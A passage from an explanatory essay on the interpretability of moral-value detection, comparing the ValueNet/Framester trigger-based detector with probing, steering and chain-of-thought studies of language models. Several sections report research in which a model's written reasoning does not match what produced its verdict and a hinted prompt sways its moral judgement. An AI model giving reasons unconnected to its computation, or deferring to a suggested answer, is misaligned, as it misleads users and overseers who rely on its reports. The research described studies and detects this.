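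Still, the graph makes the effects of an edit easy to find. FRED's output doesn't change when someone edits a trigger, so an editor can save the parsed sentences and query them to find every one the edit affects. De Giorgis and Gangemi have published their parsed graphs, which saves a lot of time because FRED is slow. Its slowness is partly why Asprino and colleagues tested only part of the Twitter corpus. A developer who retrains a language model can't run such a query and must test the model again to find out what has changed.

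Deleting a trigger word may not be a lasting repair. QUOKKA, the procedure that collects triggers, automatically adds the words that evoke each selected frame. If an editor deletes a word but leaves its frame selected, the next run will add the word again.

### Errors that leave no trace

The detector records why it found a value but not why it missed one, and most of its errors are misses. For eight of the ten moral labels, it missed at least 70% of the tweets that annotators had given that label, including 92% for authority.

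An editor can compare FRED's graph with ValueNet's triggers and usually work out whether a miss comes from the graph or from a gap in the triggers. But the editor must know both resources and must first know that the detector missed something.

### How much of the trace survives in a hybrid?

In Lazzari and colleagues' system, a language model labels the roles in a sentence, the reasoner sandra scores how well the roles fit each value's description, and a classifier chooses a value. Only sandra's step follows from the ontology. How well people can understand the last step depends on the classifier used.

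One of the classifiers, logistic regression, gives every feature a weight for each value. The features are the words in the sentence and sandra's scores for the descriptions. These are some of the heaviest:

| Value the classifier predicts | Features with the largest weights |
|---|---|
| Authority | Description of Authority (2.21), "imposed" (1.79) |
| Subversion | Description of Care (6.34), "heart" (3.70) |
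| Loyalty | Description of Fairness (3.31), "dimly" (2.50), "lit" (2.39) |
| Harm | "discovering" (2.99), "emma" (2.55) |
| Degradation | "john" (1.90), "years" (1.70) |

The weights accurately show how the classifier works, but most of the heavily weighted features are bad reasons for a classification. "John" is among the top ten features for authority, cheating and degradation, which Lazzari and colleagues attribute to the way they generated the sentences. "Dimly lit" is probably a stock phrase of the language model that wrote the sentences.

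The descriptions aren't much better. Authority is the only value whose own description is among its top ten features. The strongest sign of subversion is a good fit with Care, so a user who asked why a sentence was classified as subversive would be told that it fits Care. If sandra's scores run from 0 to 1, raising the score for Care by 0.1 nearly doubles the classifier's weight of evidence for subversion (*e*^0.634 ≈ 1.9).

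Lazzari and colleagues suggest leaving out proper names and other uninformative words. That would remove John and Emma, but not the link between Care and Subversion. Seeing that link is still useful because it shows experts a particular weakness in the ontology.

The most accurate classifier, LightGBM, explains even less. It combines many decision trees, usually tens of thousands, and Lazzari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could evaluate them one by one. They can measure each feature's overall importance, and they found the description of Authority about ten times as important as those of Oppression or Fairness, but this doesn't explain why a particular sentence received its label. A single decision tree is easy to read, but its accuracy was .42, compared with LightGBM's .62.

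### Looking for values inside a language model

Language models can also be partly inspected. Researchers can look for a human value in a model's internal activity, then change that activity to see whether the model's answers change. The second step is necessary because, as *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a program may be able to read information from a model's internal states even if the model doesn't use it.

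In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) took both steps for ten values, including patriotism, equality and curiosity, in six open models with three to nine billion parameters. They wanted to know whether a model connects an abstract value with concrete cases, as triggers do in ValueNet.

For each value, Zhang and colleagues collected 800 short passages, half of them about the value, and had GPT-4o rate how relevant each word was to it. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts these ratings from the model's internal activity. The training data contained no concrete stories, but each probe still responded more strongly to stories about its own value than to stories about the others, and the same was true of written reasoning about decisions. One story, for example, expresses curiosity without using the word by describing children who find a hidden diary in an attic and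 spend hours deciphering it.

Zhang and colleagues also shifted the models' activity along each probe's direction. This changed how often a model judged that an event was related to the value and which of two actions it chose, but not how it judged abstract passages about the value. They suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors.

There is a simpler explanation, which their own analysis partly supports. The models were already nearly certain about the abstract passages, and for the concrete cases Zhang and colleagues had removed the examples that models were too sure about. Suppose that a push multiplies the odds of "relevant" by *e*, or about 2.7:

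| Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|
| 50% | 73% |
| 99.9% | 99.96% |

The same push has a large effect on the first case and no visible effect on the second. A fair comparison would use abstract passages that the models were equally uncertain about.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is a similar study of 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It found a separate internal direction for each of the five original foundations, even in models that had only learned to predict text. Some of these directions scored not far above chance on real Reddit posts, but smaller features were often easy to interpret. In one version of Llama, for instance, the features for care included separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress.

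Pushing a model along a direction changed its answers to a moral questionnaire in nearly every case, and also shifted its answers about Schwartz's values and its political ideology. Yu and colleagues consider this evidence of a shared internal structure, since people who care more about loyalty, authority and purity also tend to be more conservative. But for a developer trying to correct one mistake, the wider shift is a side effect. Turning down purity to fix the Paris tweet might also change the model's politics, whereas deleting a trigger from ValueNet changes only the results for texts that contain it.

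### Do a model's stated reasons match its computation?

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. A current model could probably explain better than ValueNet's trace why the Macron comment is about betrayal, but its explanation might not describe what produced its answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) raises this concern about moral judgements, because a model can produce fluent moral language that has no causal connection to its verdict.

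Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested which steps in a model's written reasoning affect its answer. They had the model continue many times from just before a step and from just after it, then computed

```
effect of a step = P(same final answer, with the step)
                   − P(same final answer, before the step)
```

In one geometry problem, the model checked its work in two steps that looked equally important. One had no effect, while the other raised the probability of the final answer from 52% to 94%. Other language models that read the reasoning were poor at identifying the steps that mattered.

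Du and colleagues also gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 stories in which an online community strongly agreed that the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the model's responses had at least one step that changed the probability of the answer by more than ten percentage points. When the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, up from 37% without the hint, and only 15% of responses had such a step. So in most cases the hint had determined the verdict and the written reasoning changed little. However, they note that a step can be logically necessary and still have no measured effect if the model would reach the same answer whichever way it continued.

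Larger models may do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than others, though that study used only one kind of hint.

Researchers can also compare a model's written reasoning with its internal activity, using tools such as the Jacobian lens. Anthropic explains that the lens finds, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word later. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the lens to follow such words through a model's layers as it reasoned, and trained a classifier to recognise unfaithful reasoning. With one model, the classifier's average accuracy over five datasets was .75, compared with .50 for guessing and .58 for a language model that read only the text.

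That is an improvement, but a quarter of the judgements were still wrong. The lens also has limits as an explanation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) treats the lens's output as a description of what the model is disposed to say, not as evidence that the model uses the information. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that internal signals of this kind may capture only part of the computation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* that concepts that causally affect the answer don't always appear in the written reasoning.

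ValueNet's detector has a clear advantage here, since its trace is the lookup that produced the label. Language models may be better at giving reasons that people accept, but this too needs testing. The annotators of *MFTCXplain* marked the words that justified each moral label in 3,000 tweets. GPT-4o and another model from 2024 often chose different words, especially in languages with fewer resources. The two annotators of the Portuguese tweets didn't fully agree either, with an average overlap of .63, where 1 would mean identical choices.

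If ValueNet's detector and a current language model both processed the 704 English tweets, researchers could compare the quality of their reasons directly.

### Who keeps the graph up to date?

Even a graph that anyone can correct takes work to maintain. Filtering QUOKKA's results by hand is slow because there are more than 300 folk values and the triggers come from about ten resources. The filtering also has to continue as words and attitudes change.

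Each additional language adds work. Framester includes BabelNet, a multilingual network of concepts, which could make some triggers usable in other languages. But many triggers come from resources that describe English, and a Persian sentence would need a Persian parser or a translation into English. *MFTCXplain* found that words for virtues and vices cluster differently in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, so a correction that works in one language may not work in another.

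It is also hard to tell from public records how well the resources are maintained. OntoLearner's catalogue entry, *Framester Ontology (Framester)*, gives the current version as 1.0, last updated on 19 April 2016. This probably refers to Framester's basic vocabulary, since ValueNet's builders added their modules years later. The entry lists a Creative Commons licence, but DHARC's *Framester SPARQL Endpoint*, a University of Bologna record of the online query service, lists the service's licence as unknown. That record, the research papers and Framester's code repository also give three different addresses for the service, though these may lead to the same place.

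Users can download the whole Framester dataset from its project page instead of relying on the query service. A museum could delete the link between Muslims and Purity from its own copy the same day. It couldn't edit a closed language model this way, although it could add an instruction to the model's prompt. But other Framester users would still have the error unless the maintainers accepted the correction, and the museum would have to merge its edits with every new release. It would also still need FRED, or another parser, to turn each new text into a graph.
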